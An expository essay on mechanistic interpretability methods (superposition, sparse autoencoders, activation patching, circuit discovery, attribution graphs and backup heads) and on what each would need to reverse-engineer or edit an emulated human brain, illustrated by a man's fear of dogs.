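Suppose a layer has two units, A and B, and has to store three features. Each feature gets an arrow of length 1, and the arrows point 120 degrees apart. Feature 1 is (1, 0), feature 2 is (−0.5, 0.87) and feature 3 is (−0.5, −0.87), where the first number is unit A's activation and the second is unit B's. When several features are active, their arrows add up. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each unit's activation by the matching number in that feature's arrow and adds the products. A threshold then turns any negative result into zero.

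| Active features | Units A and B | Readings of features 1, 2 and 3 | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only feature 2 is active, feature 1 reads −0.5 because their arrows are not perpendicular. The threshold removes this error. When features 1 and 2 are both active, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are active, their arrows cancel out, and none of the features can be read from the layer. Unit A responds to all three features, so a researcher who recorded only that unit would find it polysemantic.

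If x lists the strengths of the features, the units hold h = Wx and the readings are y = [Wᵀh + b]₊. The columns of W are the arrows, b is an adjustable offset for each reading (zero in the example), and [ ]₊ applies the threshold. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses this version of the model and trains W and b to make y as close to x as possible. The product WᵀW contains all the overlaps, and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) calls it the interference matrix. In the example, it has ones on the diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else.

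Superposition helps when features are rare. Suppose each of the three features is present one percent of the time, independently of the others, and always has strength 1. A layer that gave one unit to feature 1, the other to feature 2, and ignored feature 3 would have an average squared error of 0.01. The overlapping arrangement has an error of about 0.00015, because it goes wrong only when two or more features are present at once. If each feature were present half the time, the overlapping arrangement would be slightly worse, with an error of 0.56 against 0.5. Training therefore tends to produce superposition when a network has to keep track of many things that seldom matter, as is broadly true of both language and everyday life.

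Real layers have thousands of units, and a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of nearly perpendicular arrows. Each overlap between arrows is then small, but there are many of them. Elhage and colleagues expect real networks to show superposition too, along with the mixture of clean and polysemantic units that they saw within one layer. They are much less sure that neat geometric arrangements like the triangle will carry over.

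### Sparse autoencoders

If only a few features are active at a time, a program might be able to work out which few they are. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to do this. Researchers run the original network on a large body of text, record the activations a at one layer, and train the autoencoder to rewrite each recording as a short selection from a long list of possible features. It has two steps:

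f = σ(E·a + e)

â = D·f + d

The encoder E turns the activations into a list f of feature strengths, which is usually many times longer than a. The function σ sets most of them to zero. The decoder D then tries to rebuild the original activations from the few that remain, and each column of D is the arrow of one feature. The constants e and d shift the results. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the training loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, as

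L = |a − â|² + λ·S(f)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. S(f) grows with the number or strength of the active features, and λ sets its weight. The error term ties the features to the network's activations, while the penalty discourages the autoencoder from copying those activations by using every feature at once. Some versions add a term that brings unused features back into use. A popular variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest features.

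The autoencoder's features come without labels. Researchers interpret each one afterwards by reading the passages of text that activate it, or by prompting a language model to describe what those passages have in common.

Anthropic brought the method to prominence. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues there applied it to a small transformer and found many features that each responded to one recognisable thing. One responded to base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. Leask and colleagues recount that in a larger autoencoder this feature split into three, for letters, for digits and for base64 that encodes text. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. Their larger autoencoder had features for particular chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. Researchers could also steer a network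 by turning features up or down.

Some researchers hoped the method would eventually list every feature in a network, so that people could check claims such as "this model will never lie." A similar list for an emulated brain would identify its working parts, which the wiring diagram does not do.

### Whether the features belong to the network

If an autoencoder discovers parts that are really there, it should find the same ones whatever random numbers its training starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random start. They then matched the features as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if its two features pointed in nearly the same direction. The two autoencoders shared 42 percent of their features on Pythia 160M, a small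 language model, and 30 percent on the larger Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features had clear meanings, so any single run misses real regularities that another would catch. Older autoencoders that penalise the total strength of active features agree more often than TopK ones. Still, agreement fell as the autoencoders grew, which makes it less likely that using more computing power would reveal the true list of features. Paulo and Belrose regard the features as one useful way among several of dividing up the activations.

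Leask and colleagues also tested the hope by comparing autoencoders of different sizes. They used eight, with 768 to 98,304 features, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2. Adding some features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one improved the reconstruction, so the smaller one had missed something altogether. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

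Other features in the larger autoencoders were combinations of simpler ones. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder can use six features and switch on two of them for a blue square. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, and switch on only one. The penalty in the loss favours using nine features, even if the network handles colour and shape separately. To see how common this is, Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the arrows of 49,152 features. It rewrote each arrow as a combination of about four out of 2,304 simpler ones. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with E.

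This shows that the Einstein feature is not a basic part, but the simpler features may not be basic either. They accounted for only 55 percent of the variation among the arrows, leaving out much of what distinguishes one feature from another. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a unique and complete list of basic parts, and advise researchers to choose a size to suit the task.

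Recordings alone are not enough to separate some parts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that only tries to reconstruct the data can reliably tell them apart without further assumptions. If the man who fears dogs is frightened by every dog he meets, recordings of his ordinary life would contain "dog" and "fear of dogs" only as a single pattern. An operator with full access could break the link, for example by clamping the neurons that drive his alarm while he looks at a dog, but would have to suspect that the two were separate to think of the experiment.

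Nobody has a true list of a real network's features to compare against, so some researchers test autoencoders on artificial data made from features they chose themselves. In one such test, reported in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the autoencoders recovered 9 percent of the true features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found nearly perfect recovery on another kind of artificial data, provided that the autoencoder was large enough and the penalty was neither too weak nor too strong. The method can therefore work when the data suit its assumptions, but researchers disagree about whether the activations of real networks do.

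Heap and colleagues' main experiment tested the scores that researchers use to judge features. A language model writes a description of a feature, and the score measures how well the description predicts when the feature will be active. The team trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, especially with the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models, even though the random copies had learned nothing.

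This is probably because a random network still turns the same word into much the same activations every time. An autoencoder can find a feature that is active on one particular word, and a language model can describe that feature easily, even though it did not come from training. The features of the random networks tended to respond to single words, whereas those of the trained networks became more abstract in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore argue that a good average score does not prove that an autoencoder has found something real in a trained network, but they do not claim that autoencoders never do. Similarly, many tidy features in an emulated brain might reflect the structure of sights and sounds and reveal little about what the brain does with them.

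### Whether the features are useful

An imperfect list of parts could still be worth having if it helped people do something they otherwise could not. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They tried to detect requests with harmful intent from the activations of Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion weights. Their baseline was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations with weights fitted to labelled examples. They expected a handful of autoencoder features to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a few meaningful concepts should be less prone to accidental patterns in the training data.

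They trained the detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, some disguised with tricks that were absent from the training examples. The linear probe scored 0.999, where 1 means that every harmful request ranks above every harmless one and 0.5 is guessing. A single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. About twenty features together could, but they did clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed about half the gap. A linear probe also scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar requests when it used the autoencoder's reconstruction, so the reconstruction was missing relevant information.

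The team moved most of its effort elsewhere, citing this result and several others. One came from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which found that simple baselines could match autoencoders even at finding flaws in datasets, which had seemed one of autoencoders' strengths. Smith and colleagues, however, found autoencoders useful for this. For example, a feature that separated harmful from harmless requests very well turned out to respond to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions.

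Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that this was the wrong test, because even a perfect decomposition into human concepts might not beat an ordinary probe at classification. A commenter in the same discussion added that the network might have its own concept, close to harmful intent but not identical, and that this was the one worth finding. A general who recruits foreign troops whose idea of honour differs subtly from his own will predict their behaviour better by understanding their idea than by testing them for his. The commenter suggested testing features on how well they predict what the network does next.

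That objection matters for brains. An operator who can already label the moments when the man is afraid of a dog can fit a probe and needs no autoencoder. The probe would show that the activity it reads contains information about the fear, but not that the brain uses that pattern to produce the fear. It also cannot reveal concepts that nobody thought to label, which a redesigner would want to know about before changing anything. Marks himself was content to treat autoencoders as sophisticated clustering, loosely connected to the network's mechanisms, and thought that rough understanding could be useful. It may be enough to suggest where to look, but an edit requires a closer understanding of the mechanisms.

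### Building clean parts, or taking the weights apart

Another approach is to prevent tangling during training rather than undo it afterward. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each layer's tables of weights to zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each unit had few connections, which made it hard for a concept to be spread across many units.

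The team then gave the networks twenty simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close quoted text. For each task, they removed as many units as they could without losing performance. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks of similar ability. The circuit for quotation marks needed nine connections. One unit is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the network uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to predict the closing mark.

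Another circuit decides how many brackets should close a list. It averages a "bracket detector" over all the preceding text, so the team predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the network close a nested list with too few brackets. The network made this mistake, and so did similarly capable ordinary networks, which suggests that they use a related procedure. Understanding the parts let the team predict behavior in an untested case, which a redesigner would also need to do.

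Understanding one circuit took a researcher about a day, and the team had chosen three that looked simple. Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times more computing than ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the best models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports the claim that the weights of sparse networks are easier to read. It reports that a substantial fraction of their nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary networks.

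An emulated brain can't be trained from scratch, because its value lies in being a copy of a particular person, so the bridges that Gao and colleagues tried are more relevant here. A bridge is a pair of small translators between an existing network and a sparse companion network. The team trains the companion and the translators together until activations can pass between the two networks at any layer without spoiling the output. They found the unit for quotation type in the companion, changed its value from double to single, and translated the change back. The original network then became much more likely to close a quotation with a single mark. A second attempt, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary and propose building companions that cover only a narrow but important range of behaviour.

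Parameter decomposition splits a trained network's weights into simpler components that add up to the original, without changing the network. Gao and colleagues mention two such methods from 2025, which look for components such that the network uses only a few of them for each input. For example, suppose two inputs feed two outputs through a table of weights, with 3 and 1 in the first row and 1 and 3 in the second. This table is the sum of one with 2 in every position and another with 1 and −1 in the first row and −1 and 1 in the second. If the two inputs are equal, the second component contributes nothing, and if they are opposite, the first contributes nothing. Each component therefore handles one of these input patterns, while each weight of 3 is involved in both.

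Dividing up a network's weights is an attractive approach for a brain because it requires no retraining and describes mechanisms rather than momentary activity. It is still unproven, however. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* describes an interpretable way to divide the weights of ordinary networks as something the field has yet to find.

### Starting from what the network can say

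In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They proposed using it to identify patterns by their effects on a network's output. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change, which here gives how much each output would shift if an internal activation shifted slightly. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens averages these effects over many contexts to pick out the concepts that the network is "poised to verbalize". Each pattern is labelled with the words it makes more likely, so nobody has to guess the label from examples.

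Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting set of patterns the J-space. They report that the model can describe its contents, call them up and hold them on request, use them for unwritten intermediate steps of reasoning, and pass them to many other computations. Most of the model's processing happens outside the J-space. This arrangement resembles the one in global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small selection of its contents widely available and that people experience this selection as conscious. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who work on the theory, describe the space as occupying a band of intermediate layers. Their commentary grew out of several rounds of discussion with one of the J-space researchers, who revised the work partly in response. Hugging Face's explanatory article *J-Space* reproduces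 a small example on an open model and adds that the result does not settle whether the model has experiences.

The main limit of the lens for finding parts is that, by definition, it finds only what a network could put into words, so it misses anything that influences behaviour without becoming available for speech. An operator could try something similar on an emulated person by nudging a group of neurons in many copies and noting which words become more likely. This might find the man's thought that the dog will bite, but it would probably miss the pattern that raises his heart rate before he has noticed the dog.

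### Candidate parts in a brain

Neurons differ in shape, active genes, location and the transmitter they release to signal to other cells, whereas the units in a layer of an artificial network are all of one kind. Most neurons either excite or inhibit their targets, while an artificial unit can do both. An emulation could store these properties as labels for each neuron if the scan recorded them. In some cases, the labels nearly identify a cell's function. For example, a small group of neurons in the hypothalamus releases orexin, and people who lose these cells develop narcolepsy, with sudden attacks of sleep. Anyone who wanted to change an emulated person's wakefulness could start with these cells.

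The labels are therefore likely to be most useful in the lower structures, which Smigrodzki conceded were tangled and hardwired. They are probably much less useful in the cortex, where he expected a modular design. Broadly similar cell types appear in areas that process faces and areas that process language, so a cell's type doesn't show whether it helps to store a face, a rule of grammar or a fear of dogs. Those differences lie in the connections, as they do in an artificial network.

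Cortical neurons also resemble polysemantic units. When an animal has to remember which picture it saw and which rule applies, many neurons in the front of its brain respond to mixtures of the two, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. Some of this may be superposition, which an autoencoder could in principle undo, but a mixture can also be a meaningful part in its own right.

Suppose a monkey has to press a lever if a light is red under rule 1 or green under rule 2, and otherwise keep still. Let c be 1 for red and 0 for green, and let r be 1 for rule 1 and 0 for rule 2. No threshold on a weighted sum of c and r can separate the two cases for pressing from the two for keeping still. If we add a neuron m that fires (m = 1) only when the light is red and rule 1 applies, and is otherwise 0, the sum 1 − c − r + 2m is 1 whenever the monkey should press and 0 whenever it should not. A researcher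 who described m as a blend of colour and rule, and split it into those two features, would have removed the combination that makes the decision possible. The same problem arises with Leask and colleagues' blue square, which may be an artefact of the penalty or a combination that the network uses. Recordings alone often cannot show which, so the operator has to change the part and see what else changes.

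The idea behind autoencoders came partly from neuroscience. Heap and colleagues trace it to work from the 1990s, which showed that cells in the visual cortex respond as they would if the brain represented images with few active neurons at a time. The method may therefore suit brains reasonably well, and researchers have begun to use it in neuroscience. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies a TopK autoencoder to a transformer trained on neural recordings, so the features it finds belong to the transformer and only indirectly to the brain. With an emulation, researchers could apply the method to the emulated neurons directly.

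The amount of data needed would be large but attainable. Leask and colleagues trained their autoencoders for GPT-2 on 300 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads, and Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion for Pythia. If a tenth of a second of brain activity counted as one token, which is only a guess, these would correspond to about one year and 25 years of a person's life. A thousand copies of the emulation could live through 25 years of varied situations in nine days each. But the copies would all share one person's habits, so separating features that always occur together in that person's life would still require deliberate experiments.

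## Tracing how the parts work together

A list of parts does not show how they affect one another. If one pattern of activity in the emulated man appears whenever he sees a dog, and another whenever he is alarmed, the first may cause the second, or the sound of barking may cause both. To find out, researchers have to change one pattern and see whether the other changes.

### Copying a value from one run into another

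The usual way to trace how the parts of an artificial network work together is activation patching. Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a language model should complete with "Mary". A researcher writes a second sentence with the same grammar but three unrelated names, then runs the network on both sentences and stores every activation. She runs the original sentence again, but at one place in the network she replaces the activation with the one stored from the second sentence. All later parts recompute their values from this altered input, and she compares the final output with that of the original run. If the network no longer favours "Mary", information about the names normally passes through that place. She repeats the experiment for each place she wants to test.

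A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Wang, Variengien and colleagues used these scores in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) to measure the effect of a patch in GPT-2 small. Over many sentences like the one about Mary and John, the right name scored 3.56 higher than the wrong one on average. The more a patch reduces this gap, the more the network relied on the value the patch replaced.

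They also used a narrower version called path patching, which sends the foreign value along only one route, for example into a single later part, while everything else still receives the original. This shows where a part sends its information as well as whether the part matters.

Replacing a part's output with its value from another run disrupts other parts less than switching the part off. The simplest ablation sets the output to zero, but the part may never produce a zero in normal use, and later parts may depend on its usual level. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from setting outputs to zero. The part does produce the value taken from the second sentence, and since the two sentences differ only in their names, the swap removes information about names and little else.

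An operator could do the same with the man who fears dogs. The operator starts two copies of him from one snapshot, then shows the first a dog and the second a sheep of the same size. The operator then copies the activity of one group of neurons from the first man into the second. If the second man flinches at the sheep, that group carries something that leads to the fear.

### A network that researchers explained completely

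The clearest success so far concerns a network that adds numbers modulo a prime p, keeping only the remainder after division by p. Modulo 7, for example, 3 + 5 = 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to do this with p = 113. It had one layer, with 512 units in its main block, and roughly 230,000 weights. They showed it 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it only memorised them, but after about 10,000 passes through the examples it also began to answer nearly all the other pairs correctly, a late jump that researchers call "grokking".

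The network had learned to add by turning around a circle. It represents a number a by the angle 2πka/p, where k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers 0 to p − 1 wind around the circle. To add b, it turns by b's angle as well. Each possible answer c then gets the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

A cosine is largest, at 1, when its angle is a whole number of turns, which happens here only if c is the correct remainder. For a = 3, b = 5, p = 7 and k = 1, the scores are:

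| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

The score peaks at c = 1, the correct answer. The network's first table of weights converts each number directly into the sine and cosine of its angle, so the network never handles the angles themselves. The layer then multiplies these together according to a school formula, cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, where A and B are the two angles. The network uses a similar formula to bring in c at the end.

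With p = 113, a single wave would separate the answers poorly because, for k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. The network therefore adds waves for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which all peak at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere. If the five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

Nanda and colleagues had strong evidence that the network works this way. Removing any one of the five waves from the output made the network perform much worse, while removing everything except the five waves reduced its already tiny error by 70 percent. They also found that 433 of the 512 units closely followed a simple formula based on a single k. When they replaced those units' activations with the values the formulas gave, the error rose by only 3 percent. This goes further than patching, because the inserted values came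 from the explanation rather than from another run.

The analysis took a great deal of manual work, even though the network does one task and has only 12,769 possible inputs. It also depended on a lucky clue from Tom Lieberum, a member of the team, who had noticed that activations inside the network rose and fell regularly as the input numbers increased. This suggested breaking the activations into waves.

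Neural networks learn multiplication modulo a prime as well as they learn addition, but earlier analyses found every possible wave in them at once and no visible procedure. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this was because the analyses used waves suited to addition. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents. For example, 3 is 3¹ and 5 leaves the same remainder as 3⁵, so their product is 3⁶, which leaves remainder 1. When researchers order the numbers by exponent, only a few waves appear, and the network turns out to add the exponents. Researchers had full access to these networks and knew exactly what task they performed, but couldn't see the procedure until somebody arranged the data properly. Reverse-engineering an emulated brain would be harder still in this respect, because nobody knows how to arrange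 the data to find a memory or a fear.

### A circuit in a language model

A circuit is a set of parts and connections that together carry out one identifiable computation. Wang and colleagues found the best-known one in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. At each word of a text, an attention head selects some of the words so far and copies information from them.

The team worked backwards from the output. Path patching showed that three heads in the later layers directly raised the score of the right name. These heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy whatever name they attend to, so the team called them name movers. The team then found four heads in the middle layers that steer the name movers away from "John". When they patched these four, the name movers paid more attention to "John". The four heads rely in turn on earlier ones that detect that "John" has already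 appeared. The model therefore detects the repeated name, suppresses attention to it and copies the remaining name. Much of the suppression works by signalling the position of the repeated name rather than which name it is.

The complete circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. When the team replaced the output of every other head with average values, but left the blocks of ordinary units between the attention layers untouched, the network kept 87 percent of its preference for the right name. Two of the circuit's heads pushed against the right answer, which may keep the network from being too confident when it is wrong.

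The explanation also led to a prediction that if the network rejects whichever name it has seen twice, an extra sentence repeating "Mary" should confuse it. With that sentence added, the network preferred "John" in 23 percent of cases, compared with under 1 percent normally. Repeating "John" instead did no harm. Wang and colleagues admit that somebody could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, and that they do not fully understand what the network does with these sentences. A first look at the next larger GPT-2 also suggested more complicated behaviour. Even so, their work shows that people can trace a computation through a network that learned from ordinary text, at least when the task is simple enough to state in one line.

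### Attribution graphs

In 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic developed a way to trace features, rather than whole heads, through much larger models. The blocks of ordinary units are the main difficulty, because superposition mixes many features together in them. The team therefore trained a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts a block's output from its input instead of reconstructing the activations at one place. It uses only a few active features at a time. In their version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Replacing the blocks with these features gives a replacement model that behaves roughly like the original but has parts that are easier to interpret.

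For a particular prompt, the researchers make each attention head attend to the same words as in the original model and add a correction for the transcoder's errors. The replacement then gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and a program can calculate one feature's influence on another as a sum of products. The result is an attribution graph, whose points are the words of the prompt, the active features, the corrections and the likely next words. Its arrows show how strongly each point influences later ones. A program then removes the weak points and arrows. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph shows features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, which lead to "Austin". The model therefore worked out the state before the city, rather than recalling a stock phrase.

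Each graph covers only one prompt. Because the attention heads are fixed, the graph cannot explain why they attended to particular words, and each correction stands for part of the computation that remains unexplained. The graph also describes the replacement model, so the researchers have to check its accuracy by altering features in the original. They found the graphs informative for only a minority of the prompts they tried. The equivalent for an emulated brain would be an incomplete account of one thought on one occasion, and perhaps only a minority of occasions would yield one. This could still be a good way to form hypotheses about the man's fear, since the operator can examine as many occasions as he likes.

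### When other parts take over

Wang and colleagues also removed all the name movers at once, expecting the network to fail if they had found them all. Its preference for the right name fell by only 5 percent. Other heads, some of which had been doing something quite different, had started to copy the name.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a language model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport a certain player plays. For each prompt, they measured how much each layer directly added to the score of the model's preferred answer. They then disabled one attention layer, by replacing its activations with ones from other prompts, and measured all the layers again.

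Disabling a layer usually lowered the score of the leading answer by less than the layer itself had added. The drop should have been at least that large, and probably larger, since later layers lose information they need. It was smaller because a later attention layer added more than before, and some late blocks, which normally lower the score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70 percent of the loss, so removing a layer that adds 10 points would lower the score by only about 3. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

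Wang and colleagues had suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units so that the network learns not to depend on any one of them. But McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout and still compensated. They conjecture that training sometimes breaks a part by accident, which would favour networks that can cope with the damage, but they did not test this.

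Layers of a network also counteract one another when nobody has removed anything. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the activations that pass through the network. In five of the seven families of open models it examined, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had written. This pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger later. When the researchers changed how strongly one layer wrote, the next adjusted its correction to match. They interpret this as one layer proposing features and the next removing those that do not fit. If they are right, some of the features that an autoencoder finds at one layer are only proposals, which the next layer partly cancels.

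Because other parts can compensate, ablation makes a part with a good backup look unimportant, and McGrath and colleagues point out that important parts may be the most likely to have one. An operator with full access can get around this by removing one part while holding every other part at the values it had in the intact run. Nothing can then compensate, so he can measure how much the part itself contributes. But if he wants to cure the man's fear, he also has to let everything run freely, because the rest of the man's brain will respond to the edit. An edit that weakens the right connections could fail because another route produces the same alarm.

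### How hard the search can be

Because one part can stand in for another, researchers also have to remove parts in combination, and the number of combinations grows very fast as parts are added. The 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit form about 67 million possible sets. To confirm that the circuit was missing nothing, the team would have had to remove each set from both the circuit and the whole network and check that the two still behaved alike. They could test only a sample, but when they searched for sets that would make the two behave differently, they found some for which the difference was almost as large as the network's entire original preference.

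Some mathematicians and cognitive scientists have asked whether a cleverer search could avoid this problem. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, reported proofs that finding circuits remains computationally hard even if researchers overcome many other obstacles or settle for an approximate answer. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, extended the analysis to many versions of the problem and found that a large share of them are intractable. For these versions, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is wrong, any method guaranteed to solve every case would become impractically slow as the network grows. Full access to an emulated brain removes noise, missing data and limits on experiments, but it doesn't remove this difficulty.

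These results concern the worst case, however. They show that no efficient method works for every possible network, including networks designed to be as confusing as possible. They do not show that trained networks, or brains shaped by evolution and experience, are nearly that hard to understand. Planning the shortest route through a long list of cities is also intractable in the worst case, yet delivery companies find good routes every day. A handful of people worked out how the modular addition network computes its answers. But nobody has proved that typical networks are easy to understand, and success on a few simple tasks is weak evidence about the rest of what a large model does.

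The difficulty also depends on what kind of circuit researchers want. The most demanding goal in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) is the smallest possible circuit that does the same job as the network. A much weaker goal is a circuit that works and contains at least one part whose removal breaks it. A program can find such a circuit by listing the parts in some order, removing half, and checking whether the rest still works. If it does, the program removes more parts, and if it doesn't, the program puts some back. It halves the number of parts it moves each time until it finds the one whose removal breaks the circuit. For GPT-2 small's 144 heads, this takes about eight checks.

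The drawback is that the circuit may contain many unnecessary parts. Even a stricter search can stop at a needlessly complicated circuit, as Hadad and colleagues illustrate with a toy network. It has two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and six parts. Part 1 passes on y, and parts 2 and 3 each pass on x. Parts 4 and 5 each give 1 if x and y differ, and part 6 always gives 0. The network adds up the six results and reports 1 if the total is odd, so its output always equals y. Parts 2 and 4 together produce this output and neither can do so alone, so a search could stop there, with a roundabout calculation that uses x. Yet part 1 also produces the output by itself. An operator who found only the roundabout circuit would have an explanation that gives the right output every time, and no sign that a simpler one fits equally well.

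In 2026, Hadad and colleagues introduced a way to prove that a circuit agrees with its network. Researchers normally check this on a sample of inputs, but the two can still disagree on inputs in between. Hadad and colleagues join the network and the circuit into one program that receives a single input. Software for verifying neural networks then tries to prove that the two outputs differ by no more than a set amount for every input in a chosen region, such as all slightly altered versions of a photograph. In tests on image-recognition networks, ordinary circuits stopped agreeing with the network after tiny changes to the image, while theirs were guaranteed to agree, though only within the chosen region. For a circuit behind a man's fear of dogs, that region would have to include every dog he might meet, in every mood, and no one knows how to describe it.

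### What changes in a brain

Researchers developed these methods for networks in which signals flow one way. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define a circuit as a directed graph without cycles, so no chain of arrows returns to where it started. When a transformer processes a word, each layer acts once, in order, so tracing causes backwards from the output eventually leads to the input. Brain areas mostly send signals in both directions, which creates loops, and tracing backwards through a loop never ends.

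An operator can remove the loops by treating each neuron at each moment as a separate part, since a cause always comes before its effect. But with steps of a thousandth of a second, one second of activity in a human brain's roughly 86 billion neurons gives 86 trillion parts. The operator would then have to compress the resulting graph into something like "these two groups keep each other active until the dog is gone". This has some precedent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares recent work on circuits with research from the 1990s on recurrent networks, which contain feedback. Researchers at that time described some of these networks as finite state automata, which are lists of possible states with rules for moving between them.

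Brains are also never at rest. A transformer starts each prompt from the same blank state, but a man who sees a dog may already be hungry, tired or thinking about something else. Snapshots solve part of the problem, because the operator can start both runs from the same state. Timing is harder, because if the man notices the dog slightly sooner than his copy notices the sheep, activity copied at the same clock time will come from different stages of recognition. The operator would have to match the runs by events and hold the patched activity long enough to have an effect, but not so long that the brain enters a state it would never reach by itself.

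Slow chemical signals create a different problem, because the links they form may not appear in neurons' firing at all. An animal that eats something new learns to avoid the taste if it feels sick a few hours later, but not if it feels sick within minutes or only days later. Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015) found a likely reason in the insular cortex, a region that processes taste. A new taste sets off two chemical changes inside neurons there. Both begin 15 to 30 minutes later, but one fades after about three hours and the other after about eight. Nausea signals that arrive in that time presumably act on neurons that are still chemically changed.

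An operator could test this by patching an emulation that included these chemicals. One copy of the man drinks an unfamiliar juice while another drinks water. Four hours later, the operator copies the chemical state of the insular cortex from the first copy to the second, then makes the second feel sick. If the second refuses the juice the next day, although he has never tasted it, the operator has found where the brain kept the taste during those four hours. An operator who compared only spikes over the first few seconds would probably see nothing relevant. If the emulation left out the chemicals, the man would never learn the aversion.

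Many receptors respond to a transmitter by immediately changing the flow of charged particles into the cell, which is fairly easy to model. Others, called metabotropic receptors, start a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell. Depending on the cell, these reactions can change how its connections learn, which genes are active or which signalling chemicals it makes, over seconds or days. A wiring diagram does not show which of these effects a connection has, so researchers would have to find out by experiment for each type of cell. Neurons can also store information in their nuclei by changing which genes are active, and some glia, the brain's supporting cells, change their gene activity over hours.

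The usual picture of connections leaves out some links. In the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, sometimes three neurons rather than two meet at one junction, and one of them sends signals through a dendrite, a branch that normally receives them. The bursts of oxytocin neurons, which took decades to reproduce, rely on a similar reversal. In the 2008 model that reproduced them, the neurons' dendrites release oxytocin and another chemical, which spread through the surrounding fluid to neighbouring cells. A program that followed only the mapped connections would find no route between many of the oxytocin neurons, even though they fire together.

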